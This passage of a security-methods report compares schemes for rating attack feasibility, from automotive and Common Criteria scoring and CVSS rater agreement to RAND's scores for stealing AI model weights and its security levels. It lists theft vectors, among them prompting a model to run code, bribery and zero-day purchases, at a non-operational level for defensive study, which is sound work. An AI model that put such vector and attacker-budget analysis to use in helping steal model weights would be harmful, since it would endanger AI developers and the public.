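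### Experience with the automotive standard

Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier’s perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, describe the first months of applying ISO/SAE 21434 at a company that supplies car makers directly, including the difficulty of rating attack feasibility realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou's summary, they report that the points method gives inconsistent and often unrealistic results, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently. They propose modified scales, more specific interpretations of the standard and additions to the examples in its annex. The paper reports one supplier's experience and does not measure how often analysts disagree.

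Analysts could easily disagree about the window of opportunity. Suppose an attacker has to stay within Bluetooth range of a car for 20 minutes. One analyst pictures the car on the road and rates access as difficult, which scores 10 points, while another pictures it parked outside its owner's house every night and rates access as easy, which scores 1. Even a one-level disagreement can change the feasibility rating. Difficult access scores 6 points more than moderate access, so if two analysts disagree only about which of these applies, their ratings will differ whenever the lower of their totals is between 8 and 24.

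*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces expert judgement of this factor with a simulation. Breier and Hou report that this was partly because the factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. The framework combines prior information with simulation data to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds. In the case study, one attacker tries to reach one target over Bluetooth in two scenarios, each on a different British motorway.

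Two teams that run the same simulation with the same inputs should get the same answer, and a reader can see what went into it. However, the teams may disagree about which inputs to use, such as the road and the traffic. A company that uses the points table also has to decide which probabilities count as easy or difficult access. The simulation covers only one of the five factors, and a case study with a single attacker and a single target cannot show how well the approach works for other kinds of attack.

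### Different methods under one standard

Companies can also get different ratings because they use different methods. Röttgermann and colleagues encountered a variety of approaches when they assessed companies against ISO/SAE 21434. Powley and colleagues at Coventry University compared the three example methods in a draft of the standard and concluded that they are not equivalent or interchangeable. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci discuss this finding in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* and warn that choosing the wrong method can lead to misinformed decisions about risk. They recommend research into which method most closely matches real attack feasibility in each area of application.

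Their worked example, an attack on a car's electric windows, shows that even two versions of the points method can disagree. They say they follow the guidelines in Annex G, but they give every factor 1 to 4 points instead of the annex's values. They also use different bands, with a total of up to 5 meaning high feasibility, 6 to 10 medium, 11 to 15 low and 16 to 20 very low. The following table converts the levels they chose into the annex's points.

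| Attack path | Costantino and colleagues | Annex G points for the same levels |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the windows through the car's network connection | 13: low | 35: very low |
| Taking control of the windows through the network connection | 16: very low | 47: very low |
| Disabling the force sensor through the network connection | 12: low | 31: very low |
| Disabling the force sensor through the diagnostic port | 10: medium | 16 or 17: medium |

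The last path has two possible totals because the paper's shortest time level is "up to one week". Annex G splits that range in two, giving 0 points for up to a day and 1 point for up to a week.

Two of the four ratings change, although both calculations use the same five levels. Easy attacks, by contrast, can be rated lower in their version than under Annex G. Every factor adds at least 1 point in their version, so only an attack at the easiest level on all five factors can be rated high. For example, reading a chip's memory through an open debug port scores 6 (medium) in their version but 3 (high) under Annex G.

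### Experiments with related scoring systems

The closest controlled evidence is about CVSS, the system for rating software flaws that Annex G takes its exploitability formula from. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. They divided eight security problems into two sets of four and randomly assigned each participant one set. They chose common types of flaw, and metrics that experienced users had described as difficult.

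One of these metrics was the type of access an attacker needs. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of participants chose "network" and 30% chose "local". For a flaw in the document reader Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose "local" and 40% chose "network". The majority followed the official guidance in both cases. Still, two random participants would have agreed about 58% of the time on the first flaw and 52% on the second. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.33 for the first flaw and 0.21 for the second, which the researchers classify as poor. Under the automotive method based on access type, "network" means high feasibility and "local" means low, so this disagreement would move the rating by two levels.

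Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of these participants gave different severity ratings. If people often disagree with their own earlier ratings, a company cannot expect its raters to agree closely with each other.

Wunder and colleagues found that whether participants answered correctly depended more on the metric than on their work experience or knowledge of the documentation. A typical assessment took about five minutes, and 30% of participants had never read the documentation. Although 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

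Wunder and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. Holm and Afridi (2015) had 384 participants, and 38% of their ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database. Allodi and colleagues (2020) compared 73 security experts, security students and computer science students on 30 flaws. The computer science students were the least accurate, but the other two groups' scores also varied widely.

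Agreement was much higher in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments for their users. Eight participants from universities and industry rated 25 threats to the protocol on 11 CVSS metrics and ten further factors. All eight rated five of the threats, and four participants rated each of the other 20, which gave 120 sets of answers. The researchers then calculated a severity band from each set.

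Two participants' ratings of the same threat fell in the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.80. Because there were so few threats, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.52 to 0.98. Of the 120 ratings, 111 matched the original rater's band.

These participants may have agreed more than the CVSS users for several reasons. They practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire specified which system architecture to assume. The researchers measured agreement on the final band rather than on individual metrics, and had not picked metrics for being difficult. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered.

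Raters can also agree on a band while disagreeing about the attack. Suppose one analyst assumes that an attack takes an expert a month and requires restricted information, which scores 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 points. Another assumes that a proficient attacker can do it in a day with public information, but that access is difficult, which scores 3 + 10 = 13. Both rate the feasibility as high, though they disagree on four of the five factors. A trial of attack potential scoring should therefore report agreement on each factor as well as on the final rating.

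The CVSS results probably apply best to car makers' risk analyses, because in both cases analysts often work from short descriptions, choose between a few defined levels and do not test the attack. Attack potential may even be harder to rate consistently, because it requires estimating time and skill, while the type of access is a fact about the flaw. The results are less relevant to Common Criteria evaluations, where a laboratory spends much longer than five minutes on an attack, often carries it out and has to defend its score.

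### How certification schemes align their laboratories

Laboratories produce comparable scores partly because they use the same Common Criteria table and partly because certification schemes train, select and check the people who apply it.

| Measure | How it helps laboratories agree | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Evaluators compare a new attack with one that already has a score | The full calculation, if the example is public |
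| Expert groups | Members settle how to rate new attacks and tools | The resulting guidance, but usually not the discussion |
| Laboratory licensing | Only laboratories with proven skills and equipment may evaluate products | The requirements and the list of licensed laboratories |
| Review by a certification body | A certifier who sees many evaluations can question an unusual score | A summary, usually without the points |
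| Confidential attack catalogues | Laboratories try the same known attacks and rate them in the same way | Almost nothing |

Worked examples help because comparing two attacks is easier than rating one on its own. An evaluator may not know whether a new method deserves "proficient" or "expert", but can often tell that it takes more skill than a published example rated "proficient". ENISA's guidance for hardware with security boxes accordingly explains each factor separately and shows how to calculate the score of a complete attack. Public examples also let outsiders find arithmetic mistakes, such as the one in GlobalPlatform's example of an attack with two glitches.

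Expert groups keep the examples up to date. In Europe, chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certification bodies meet to discuss new attacks on smart cards. If one laboratory begins to treat a technique as routine while another still gives it points for an expert, the group can agree on a common rating. Its members also have a stake in the ratings, because a chip maker can lose its certificate if an attack is rated lower. No single side decides, because the membership is mixed, but outsiders cannot tell whether the members based a rating on the evidence or on a compromise.

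Review by a certification body also counteracts a conflict of interest. The sponsor chooses and pays the laboratory, and benefits if it finds that a successful attack was difficult. A laboratory that regularly gave generous scores might attract more customers. The certification body has no such interest in the result and can compare the score with those of other laboratories in the same national scheme. To align the national schemes, the EU also requires certification bodies that issue certificates at the higher of its two assurance levels to be assessed by their peers.

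Of the measures that improve agreement between raters, confidential catalogues reduce transparency the most. The European catalogue of attack methods for smart cards circulates only among laboratories, certification bodies and manufacturers, because its details would help attackers. It gives every laboratory the same list of known attacks to try, so a product's result depends less on which laboratory tests it. But outsiders cannot check whether the catalogue is complete or its ratings are reasonable. The certifier's review has a similar drawback, because the evaluation technical report stays confidential. Licensing and public worked examples improve agreement without hiding anything.

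The schemes do not appear to publish figures on how often two laboratories give the same attack the same score, so it is plausible but not proven that these measures work. The measures also took specialists years to develop. A company that adopts only the table would get the factors and points, but not the shared experience that helps evaluators apply them the same way.

AI developers could copy some of these measures more easily than others. They could publish invented examples of weight theft, with a level and a reason for each factor, without exposing any company's weak points. A shared catalogue of real attacks would require companies to tell each other about their incidents, and outsiders could not read it.

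### Scores from language models

Language models might make ratings more consistent, because they can apply the same instructions to thousands of attacks without tiring. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to carry out risk analyses under ISO/SAE 21434. One model constructs possible attacks on each component, another joins them into complete paths, and a third scores every step on the five factors and briefly explains each score. Car companies have used the system to generate more than 8,200 attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways an attacker could reach a goal.

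The scoring model receives similar attacks from a library as examples. The library contains about 5,000 feasibility scores from 116 threat scenarios that experts have checked, and users' corrections are added to it. The library is therefore somewhat like the worked examples in certification. But if the experts made a systematic mistake, the model is likely to repeat it in every new analysis. Two companies that correct the scores differently may also get different ratings for the same attack.

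DefenseWeaver scores a sequence of steps by taking the highest score among them on each factor. It does this even for elapsed time, so it can underestimate how long the whole sequence takes. Any two runs that assign the same levels will have the same error.

Seven security specialists compared DefenseWeaver's attack trees with trees that human experts had drawn for six systems. They gave DefenseWeaver's trees higher marks for novelty, detail and fit with each system's configuration, slightly higher marks for logic, and about the same marks for avoiding redundancy. DefenseWeaver took less than half a minute per case, and the experts took 36 minutes on average. The specialists marked only the quality of the trees, so their marks do not show whether DefenseWeaver's points match an expert's, or whether a second run would produce the same points.

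The team also tested the system's results on four cars and reports 11 practical attack paths. In two of them, the testers connected to a debug port but could not read the firmware because the chip protected it. The team chose candidates from paths that DefenseWeaver had rated at least medium in feasibility, so the tests could reveal ratings that were too high, but not easy attacks that the system had wrongly rated low.

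*Beyond the Mandate* provides better evidence on consistency between runs, although it concerns finding threats rather than scoring them. The researchers built a scanner with three parts, one that follows fixed rules and two that use a language model, and ran each part five times on 18 test cases. The rule-based part gave the same answer in all five runs of each case. Each model-based part was equally consistent in 16 cases, but in the other two it found the threat in only some runs.

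In four of the 18 cases, all three parts missed the threat in all five runs, which a reproducibility test would count as perfect agreement.

Agreement between different models would be stronger evidence than agreement between runs of one model, but models can share a bias, which averaging their scores would not remove. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models released in 2025 with human experts on cybersecurity scenarios. The models' risk ratings averaged 1.66 points lower than the experts'. In *ThreatForest* (2026), another system that generates attack trees, a model from a different family re-scored a sample of 56 outputs without seeing the first scores. Its developers treat this as an addition to review by human specialists, who make the final check.

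### Certified products with undiscovered weaknesses

Laboratories can also agree with each other and be wrong. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security laboratory NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which describes a weakness in a cryptographic library from the chip maker Infineon. He used it to extract a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to accounts. According to Roche, the weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

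If each of the 80 evaluations counts as one rater judging whether the library protects its keys, the raters agreed almost perfectly, but they were probably not independent. Laboratories can reuse results from earlier evaluations of the same component, and they work from similar lists of known attacks. These practices make their scores consistent but can also lead them to overlook the same weakness.

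The failure in this case was in the search for weaknesses. As far as is known, no laboratory found the attack, so none scored it, and a better table would not have changed the result. The case therefore does not show that the points in the table are wrong.

In an earlier case, Nemec and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that a widely used library generated weak cryptographic keys. Products containing the library included identity cards and login devices, and some were certified at EAL5 with additional requirements. An attacker could work out a device's secret key from its public key alone, without access to the device.

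Certifiers can reply that a certificate means a laboratory looked for attacks using the methods known at the time and found none within the stated band, not that the product has no weaknesses. Specialists made both discoveries, and an attack that takes an expert months to develop may score highly enough for the product to keep its certificate. The rules also provide for reassessment after new discoveries.

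This is a fair account of what a certificate means, but it is little help to a buyer who relied on one during those 14 years. Reassessment can begin only after somebody reports the weakness, and an attacker who finds it first has no reason to report it. But two well-known failures do not show how often certification fails. Nobody knows how many certified products contain undiscovered weaknesses, or how many more there would be without the evaluations.

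Agreement on scores for model weight theft would have the same limitation. Raters could give identical scores to all 38 attack vectors on RAND's list and still miss an easier one that is not on it.

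## How the feasibility of weight theft is rated now

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the main published ratings of how feasible it is to steal model weights. Its scores estimate how likely an attacker with given resources is to succeed, whereas attack potential measures the effort an attack requires. The report gives one score for each of the 190 combinations of weight-theft vector and operational capacity class.

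### Vectors and attackers

Each vector on RAND's list is one way for a thief to get closer to the weights, and a complete theft may combine several. RAND listed a vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it against real digital systems. A vector could also qualify if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public. The vectors fall into nine categories. The following table shows one example from each, with its scores from 1 (least feasible) to 5 (most feasible).

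| Category and number of vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a software flaw unknown to the vendor | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Deliberate backdoors in products or protocols | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
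| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific vectors (5) | Making a model run code by means of a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side channels, such as a computer's electromagnetic emissions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
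| Supply chain (3) | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The operational capacity classes describe the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
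| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access to the company |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
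| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. RAND acknowledges that the classes put very different kinds of resources on a single scale. A lone expert who spends two years on a theft fits none of the descriptions, so readers have to choose the closest class.

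OC3 is the most mixed class, grouping criminal gangs, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees because defending against any of them takes a similar investment. An employee may have little money or hacking skill but be allowed to work with the weights every day.

### What a score assumes

According to the note below RAND's table, a score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means above 80%.

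The score is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available security measures. If the vector consists of overcoming a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is for a company that has that defence. An AI developer with stronger security than average has to work out for itself how much lower its scores should be.

An operation counts as successful if the vector directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if the attacker needs other vectors to finish. Breaking into a random employee's device doesn't count if it leads nowhere. The 5 for social engineering at OC3 therefore means that a criminal gang is very likely to trick somebody in a way that brings it closer to the weights, not that it has more than an 80% chance of getting them.

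Each score combines three conditions: the company has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. Suppose 90% of companies have a certain weakness, 90% of attackers could exploit it where it exists, and 30% of those attackers would take the risk. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%, which scores 2. If only 30% of companies have the weakness but 90% of capable attackers would take the risk, the score is the same, even though the two cases respond differently to a change in attackers' motives. If all capable attackers became willing, the chance of success would rise to 81% in the first case but only 27% in the second.

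These scores can also differ from attack potential because they reflect willingness, while attack potential gives no points for motivation. Military takeover of a site scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5, presumably because the experts thought that a major army could enter a data centre but that a government would rarely order it to.

The report describes the attacker in two ways. The note below the table refers to an arbitrary actor from the class, but a box explaining the scores refers to the actor in the class most capable of the attack. The difference could matter most for OC3. Suppose an insider has a 70% chance of copying a file and an outside gang has a 10% chance. If the score describes the most capable actor, it is 4. If it describes an arbitrary actor, and nine in ten OC3 attackers are outside gangs, the average chance is 16% and the score is 1. The experts received the definitions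 in the box, so they probably scored the most capable actor.

RAND points out that a score covers a single operation, so the risk from repeated attempts is higher. If each operation has a 10% chance of success (a score of 1), ten independent operations have a 65% chance of at least one success. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, though not all against the same company.

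### How the experts produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and eight of those worked in security. Six worked on information security for governments, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialised in insider threats.

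The initial interviews followed a list of open questions about attacks and defences, though interviewers did not always ask every question. Experts then estimated feasibility on the five-point scale. In later rounds, they saw the tentative scores and suggested changes, and some discussed the scores at workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

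Having experts review draft scores makes good use of their limited time and lets specialists correct each other's mistakes. But an expert who left a score unchanged may have agreed with it, had no opinion or never considered it. Seeing a draft score may also lead experts to choose values closer to it. The final agreement is therefore not evidence that people working independently would reach the same scores.

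Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are not mathematical averages. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. It disregarded opinions that existing evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not use a vector that it had already used in several known cases. This is reasonable, but it is likely to push scores up more often than down, because a known attack can disprove a claim of infeasibility, while a lack of known attacks does little to disprove a high score.

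RAND warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat, because experts may not know every attack vector and states can reuse capabilities they have already paid for. Many of the national security experts said that most attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

The experts agreed most about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary digital attacks, such as using stolen passwords. They disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical attacks, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data. Side channels and direct access to many unknown software flaws at once particularly divided them. Most agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain. The table marks all five of those vectors, along with social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change quickly.

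RAND describes these disagreements by topic but doesn't show them for individual scores. If half the experts thought an attack deserved a 1 and half thought it deserved a 5, the average would be 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Side channels score 3 for OC5, but readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed about that score.

### From scores to security levels

The scores help determine which protections a company needs. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the operational capacity class with the same number. SL3, for example, should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The definition of SL5 is more cautious and requires only a plausible claim that a system would stop most of states' top-priority operations.

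Each level has a benchmark, a list of the measures a company would probably need. Measures against a vector belong to the lowest level at which the vector scores above 1 for the corresponding class. For example, bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so protection against it should start at SL3, where the benchmark introduces a programme against insider threats. Counting the scores for each class shows how many vectors this rule covers at each level.

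| Class | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Vectors above 1, to address at the corresponding level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OC2 | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| OC3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 29 |
| OC4 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 37 |
| OC5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 38 |

The largest increase is from SL2 to SL3, which adds 14 vectors. Nine vectors matter only for OC4 or OC5, although RAND counts eight in both its analysis and its conclusion. RAND probably left out military takeover, the only vector that first scores above 1 at OC5.

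The threshold of 1 is cautious, because it requires protection against attacks that may have little more than a 20% chance of success. It also makes small disagreements important, because the score that determines the security level is a 2 for 28 of the 38 vectors. If the experts had given a 1 instead, protection against 27 of these vectors would start one level higher, and no level would require protection against military takeover. If the threshold were 2 instead of 1, SL3 would have to address 19 vectors instead of 29.

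Applying the rule to the scores alone would produce a different list of benchmarks. RAND also considered how measures work together and whether a company would have a second line of defence if one measure failed, and it revised the benchmarks after consulting the experts. For example, planting a portable device scores 2 even for amateurs, but routine sweeps for unauthorised devices start only at SL3.

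Experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. More accurate feasibility scores would not settle this dispute, because the scores are for attacks on a company with basic protection, not one that has installed the SL4 measures.

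### Use in company policies

Twelve AI companies have published policies that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. RAND intended its levels as a rough blueprint for such policies, because early ones often specified the attackers to defend against but not the security measures needed.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind added recommended security levels to its policy to identify where it most needed to prevent theft (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of the policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), appeared in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

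These are largely the attackers in OC3, which SL3 is meant to stop. A reader therefore can't tell from the label alone how SL2+ differs from SL3, and would have to compare the measures. The commentary also criticises the policy for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability.

A company that claims to have reached a security level can mean that it has installed the measures in the benchmark, or that its system would withstand the corresponding attackers. An auditor could check for the measures with an inventory, but it is much harder to establish that the system would withstand the attackers. RAND says that judging which real systems meet the levels is challenging and even controversial, and that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

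Other researchers have reused the classes more than the scores. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* keeps the five classes but uses separate security levels for weights and algorithmic secrets. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* uses the classes to describe the attackers in a model of cyber risk. Neither rates the 38 vectors again, and no newer rating appears to exist.

The 2024 scores may already be too low for the weaker classes. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues consider the agents too capable for earlier, simpler test settings, and recommend tests in which defenders can detect and counter an attack. RAND gave 28 of the 38 vectors a score of 1 for OC1, an amateur with a few days and $1,000. With a capable AI agent, an amateur on the same budget could be much more likely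 to succeed, at least with the digital vectors.

### The 2026 ratings for algorithmic insights

In July 2026 RAND published a sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), on protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It keeps the five classes but rates 44 vectors. An insight can be harder to protect than weights, because someone may be able to pass it on in a short conversation.

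Twenty experts took part in a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten by submitting their answers separately. Two weeks beforehand, they received worksheets on the feasibility of the attack vectors and the effectiveness of security measures. The researchers also interviewed eight experts. The researchers compared the feasibility ratings with the ratings of the security measures to find levels that were too weak or too strong, and adjusted the benchmarks accordingly.

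The report describes the rating scale inconsistently. The methods chapter says experts made a binary judgement about each vector, and the researchers combined these judgements and converted them to a five-point scale, but the attacks chapter says experts rated each vector from 1 to 5 using the same method as in 2024.

If the conversion used the share of experts who answered yes, the 2026 scores would measure how widely experts agree that an attack is feasible, while the 2024 scores measure its chance of success. Suppose all 20 experts think an attack has a 30% chance of success and consider that high enough to call it feasible. The attack would score 5 in 2026, because everyone answered yes, but 2 on the 2024 scale.

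Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report only some of the results, such as that experts considered social engineering, exposed passwords and attacks through the software supply chain feasible even for OC1. They say the full scores are in Appendix D, but that appendix is about dividing information into separate compartments and contains no scores. The report's list of tables does not include a table of scores either.

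In 2024, attacks through code that a company includes in its own software scored only 1 for OC1. The change could mean that such attacks have become easier, that insights are easier to steal than weights, or that the rating method was different. Without the scores, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

Comparing the lists of vectors is also difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they took 38 of their 44 vectors from the earlier framework and added six, but only 30 of the 38 have a recognisable counterpart in the 2024 list. The other eight include seduction and attacks on network components. Eight vectors from 2024, such as password cracking, are missing from the new list. The researchers may have split, merged or renamed some vectors, but their report has no table matching the old names to the new ones.

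### What a reader can recompute

| Information | 2024 report on weights | 2026 report on insights |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the attacker classes | Published | Published |
| List of vectors | Published, with real cases | Published, with real cases |
| Final scores | All 190 published | Not published |
| Method of combining the answers | A rough average, with no formula | A conversion from binary answers, with no formula |
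| Individual answers or their range | Not published | Not published |

Readers of the 2024 report can use its scores to recompute results such as the number of vectors at each level, and so find the ninth vector that RAND did not count. They cannot recompute the scores themselves, which would require each expert's answers, the number of experts who commented on each vector, and a rule for combining numbers with ranges and comments. Readers of the 2026 report cannot check even the counts.

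Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A government official may know from a classified operation that a vector works, and can contribute to a score without revealing the operation. The 2026 workshop similarly promised participants that nobody would attribute their statements to them. However, the researchers could have published the number of answers and the range for each score without naming anyone.

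Neither report tests whether a second panel of experts would reach the same scores, and the choice of experts could well matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth its cost, while most experts from the intelligence community considered it essential. If experts' views of feasibility differ in the same way, a panel with more former intelligence officers would give physical attacks higher scores, and readers could not tell from the averages that the choice of panel was the reason.

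## Weight-theft vectors scored with the five factors

Attack potential doesn't depend on who carries out the attack, while RAND scores each class of attacker separately. A weight-theft vector can therefore have one attack potential but five RAND feasibility scores, and no formula converts between them.

An analyst can relate operational capacity classes to the five factors by listing the hardest level each class can manage on each factor. An attack is within a class's reach if it doesn't exceed any of those levels. Like Breier and Hou's comparison of profiles, this test uses only the order of the levels, not their points.

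The budgets and scores below are illustrative, not published ratings. They combine RAND's general descriptions of attackers and vectors with the automotive points table, and experts might choose different levels.

### A budget for each class of attacker

| Class | Elapsed time | Expertise | Knowledge of the target | Window of opportunity | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Up to one week: 1 | Proficient: 3 | Public: 0 | Easy: 1 | Standard: 0 |
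| OC2 | Up to one month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Public: 0 | Easy: 1 | Specialised: 4 |
| OC3, outside gang | Up to six months: 17 | Multiple experts: 8 | Restricted: 3 | Moderate: 4 | Bespoke: 7 |
| OC3, insider | Up to six months: 17 | Proficient: 3 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Difficult: 10 | Standard: 0 |
| OC4 | Longer: 19 | Multiple experts: 8 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Difficult: 10 | Multiple bespoke: 9 |
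| OC5 | Longer: 19 | Multiple experts: 8 | Strictly confidential: 11 | Difficult: 10 | Multiple bespoke: 9 |

Here, the window of opportunity means the most demanding access an attacker can get. Some attacks need a month inside the company, which an employee has but an outside gang usually doesn't.

RAND's definitions settle some of the entries. For example, OC2 operations last several weeks, so their time limit is one month. Others take more judgement. RAND describes an OC2 attacker as "broadly capable" in information security, which could mean proficient or expert. The definitions don't specify how much an attacker knows about the company, so that column is mostly guesswork, based on the assumptions that a gang might obtain documents the company shares with suppliers and that a senior researcher may already know its most closely guarded secrets.

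OC3 has two rows because gangs and insiders are strong on different factors. A single row with the higher of the two levels for each factor would describe ten professional hackers who all work at the company. An attack is within OC3's reach if it fits either row.

OC4 and OC5 have the same budget of 57 points, the highest total in the table. By RAND's definition, each class includes the capacities of the classes below it, so OC4 has at least the insider's knowledge and access. One year and several years both count as more than six months, and 100 people and 1,000 both count as multiple experts. The table therefore cannot describe an attack that OC5 could carry out and OC4 could not, or one that is beyond both. RAND, however, scores OC5 higher than OC4 on 24 of the 38 vectors.

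### Exposed credentials and zero-day flaws

Exposed credentials are unprotected passwords or access keys that outsiders can find. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. An attacker can search for one or buy one.

| Factor | Exposed credentials | Zero-day the attacker finds | Zero-day the attacker buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day: 0 | Up to six months: 17 | Up to one week: 1 |
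| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total and attack feasibility | 4: high | 24: low | 12: high |

An attacker with an exposed credential can log in the same day from an ordinary computer. Expertise is "proficient" because recognising what the credential opens takes some familiarity with such systems. Access is "easy" rather than "unlimited" because the company may notice an unusual login. Knowledge is public because the credential is already exposed. If the company had kept the same password secret, it could count as strictly confidential, for 11 points. The low total fits the view of the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for RAND's 2026 report. They thought that such vectors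 succeed mainly because of the defender's failures and need little technical sophistication.

Finding a zero-day means devising a new attack, which takes an expert. Time scores 17 points on the assumption that finding the flaw and developing a working attack takes more than a month but no more than six. The attacker can practise on a copy of the software, so the work needs only public information and standard equipment. Access to the company's own system can be brief, though its security staff might notice it.

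An attacker who buys an attack program spends money in place of most of the time and skill needed to develop one. The program counts as bespoke equipment because it is so expensive. RAND mentions a price of $500,000 to buy or develop a flaw in the Chrome browser as an example of how people estimate the cost of attacks. The buyer still has to fit the program to the target, so the attack is scored as requiring proficient expertise and up to a week.

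Like RAND's scores, none of these covers a complete theft, because the attacker still has to get from the first foothold to the weights.

### Comparison with RAND's scores

RAND's list has no separate entry for buying a single zero-day, so the next table scores both zero-day cases using the nearest entry, "finding and exploiting individual zero-days". Where an attack is out of reach, the table lists the factors that exceed the budget.

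| Class | Exposed credentials | RAND score | Zero-day found | Zero-day bought | RAND score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Within reach | 3 | Out of reach: time, expertise | Out of reach: equipment | 1 |
| OC2 | Within reach | 3 | Out of reach: time | Out of reach: equipment | 2 |
| OC3 | Within reach | 4 | Within reach | Within reach | 4 |
| OC4 | Within reach | 5 | Within reach | Within reach | 5 |
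| OC5 | Within reach | 5 | Within reach | Within reach | 5 |

Every attack within reach has a RAND score of at least 3, and every attack out of reach has a 1 or a 2. This is weak evidence for the method because it covers only two of the 38 vectors, and RAND's scores were already public when the levels and budgets were chosen. In a proper test, people would set the budgets first and then score many vectors without seeing RAND's results.

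The comparison also depends on the threshold for "feasible". RAND's threshold is a score above 1, so finding and using a zero-day counts as feasible for OC2, with a 20–40% chance of success, but the budget test rates it as infeasible.

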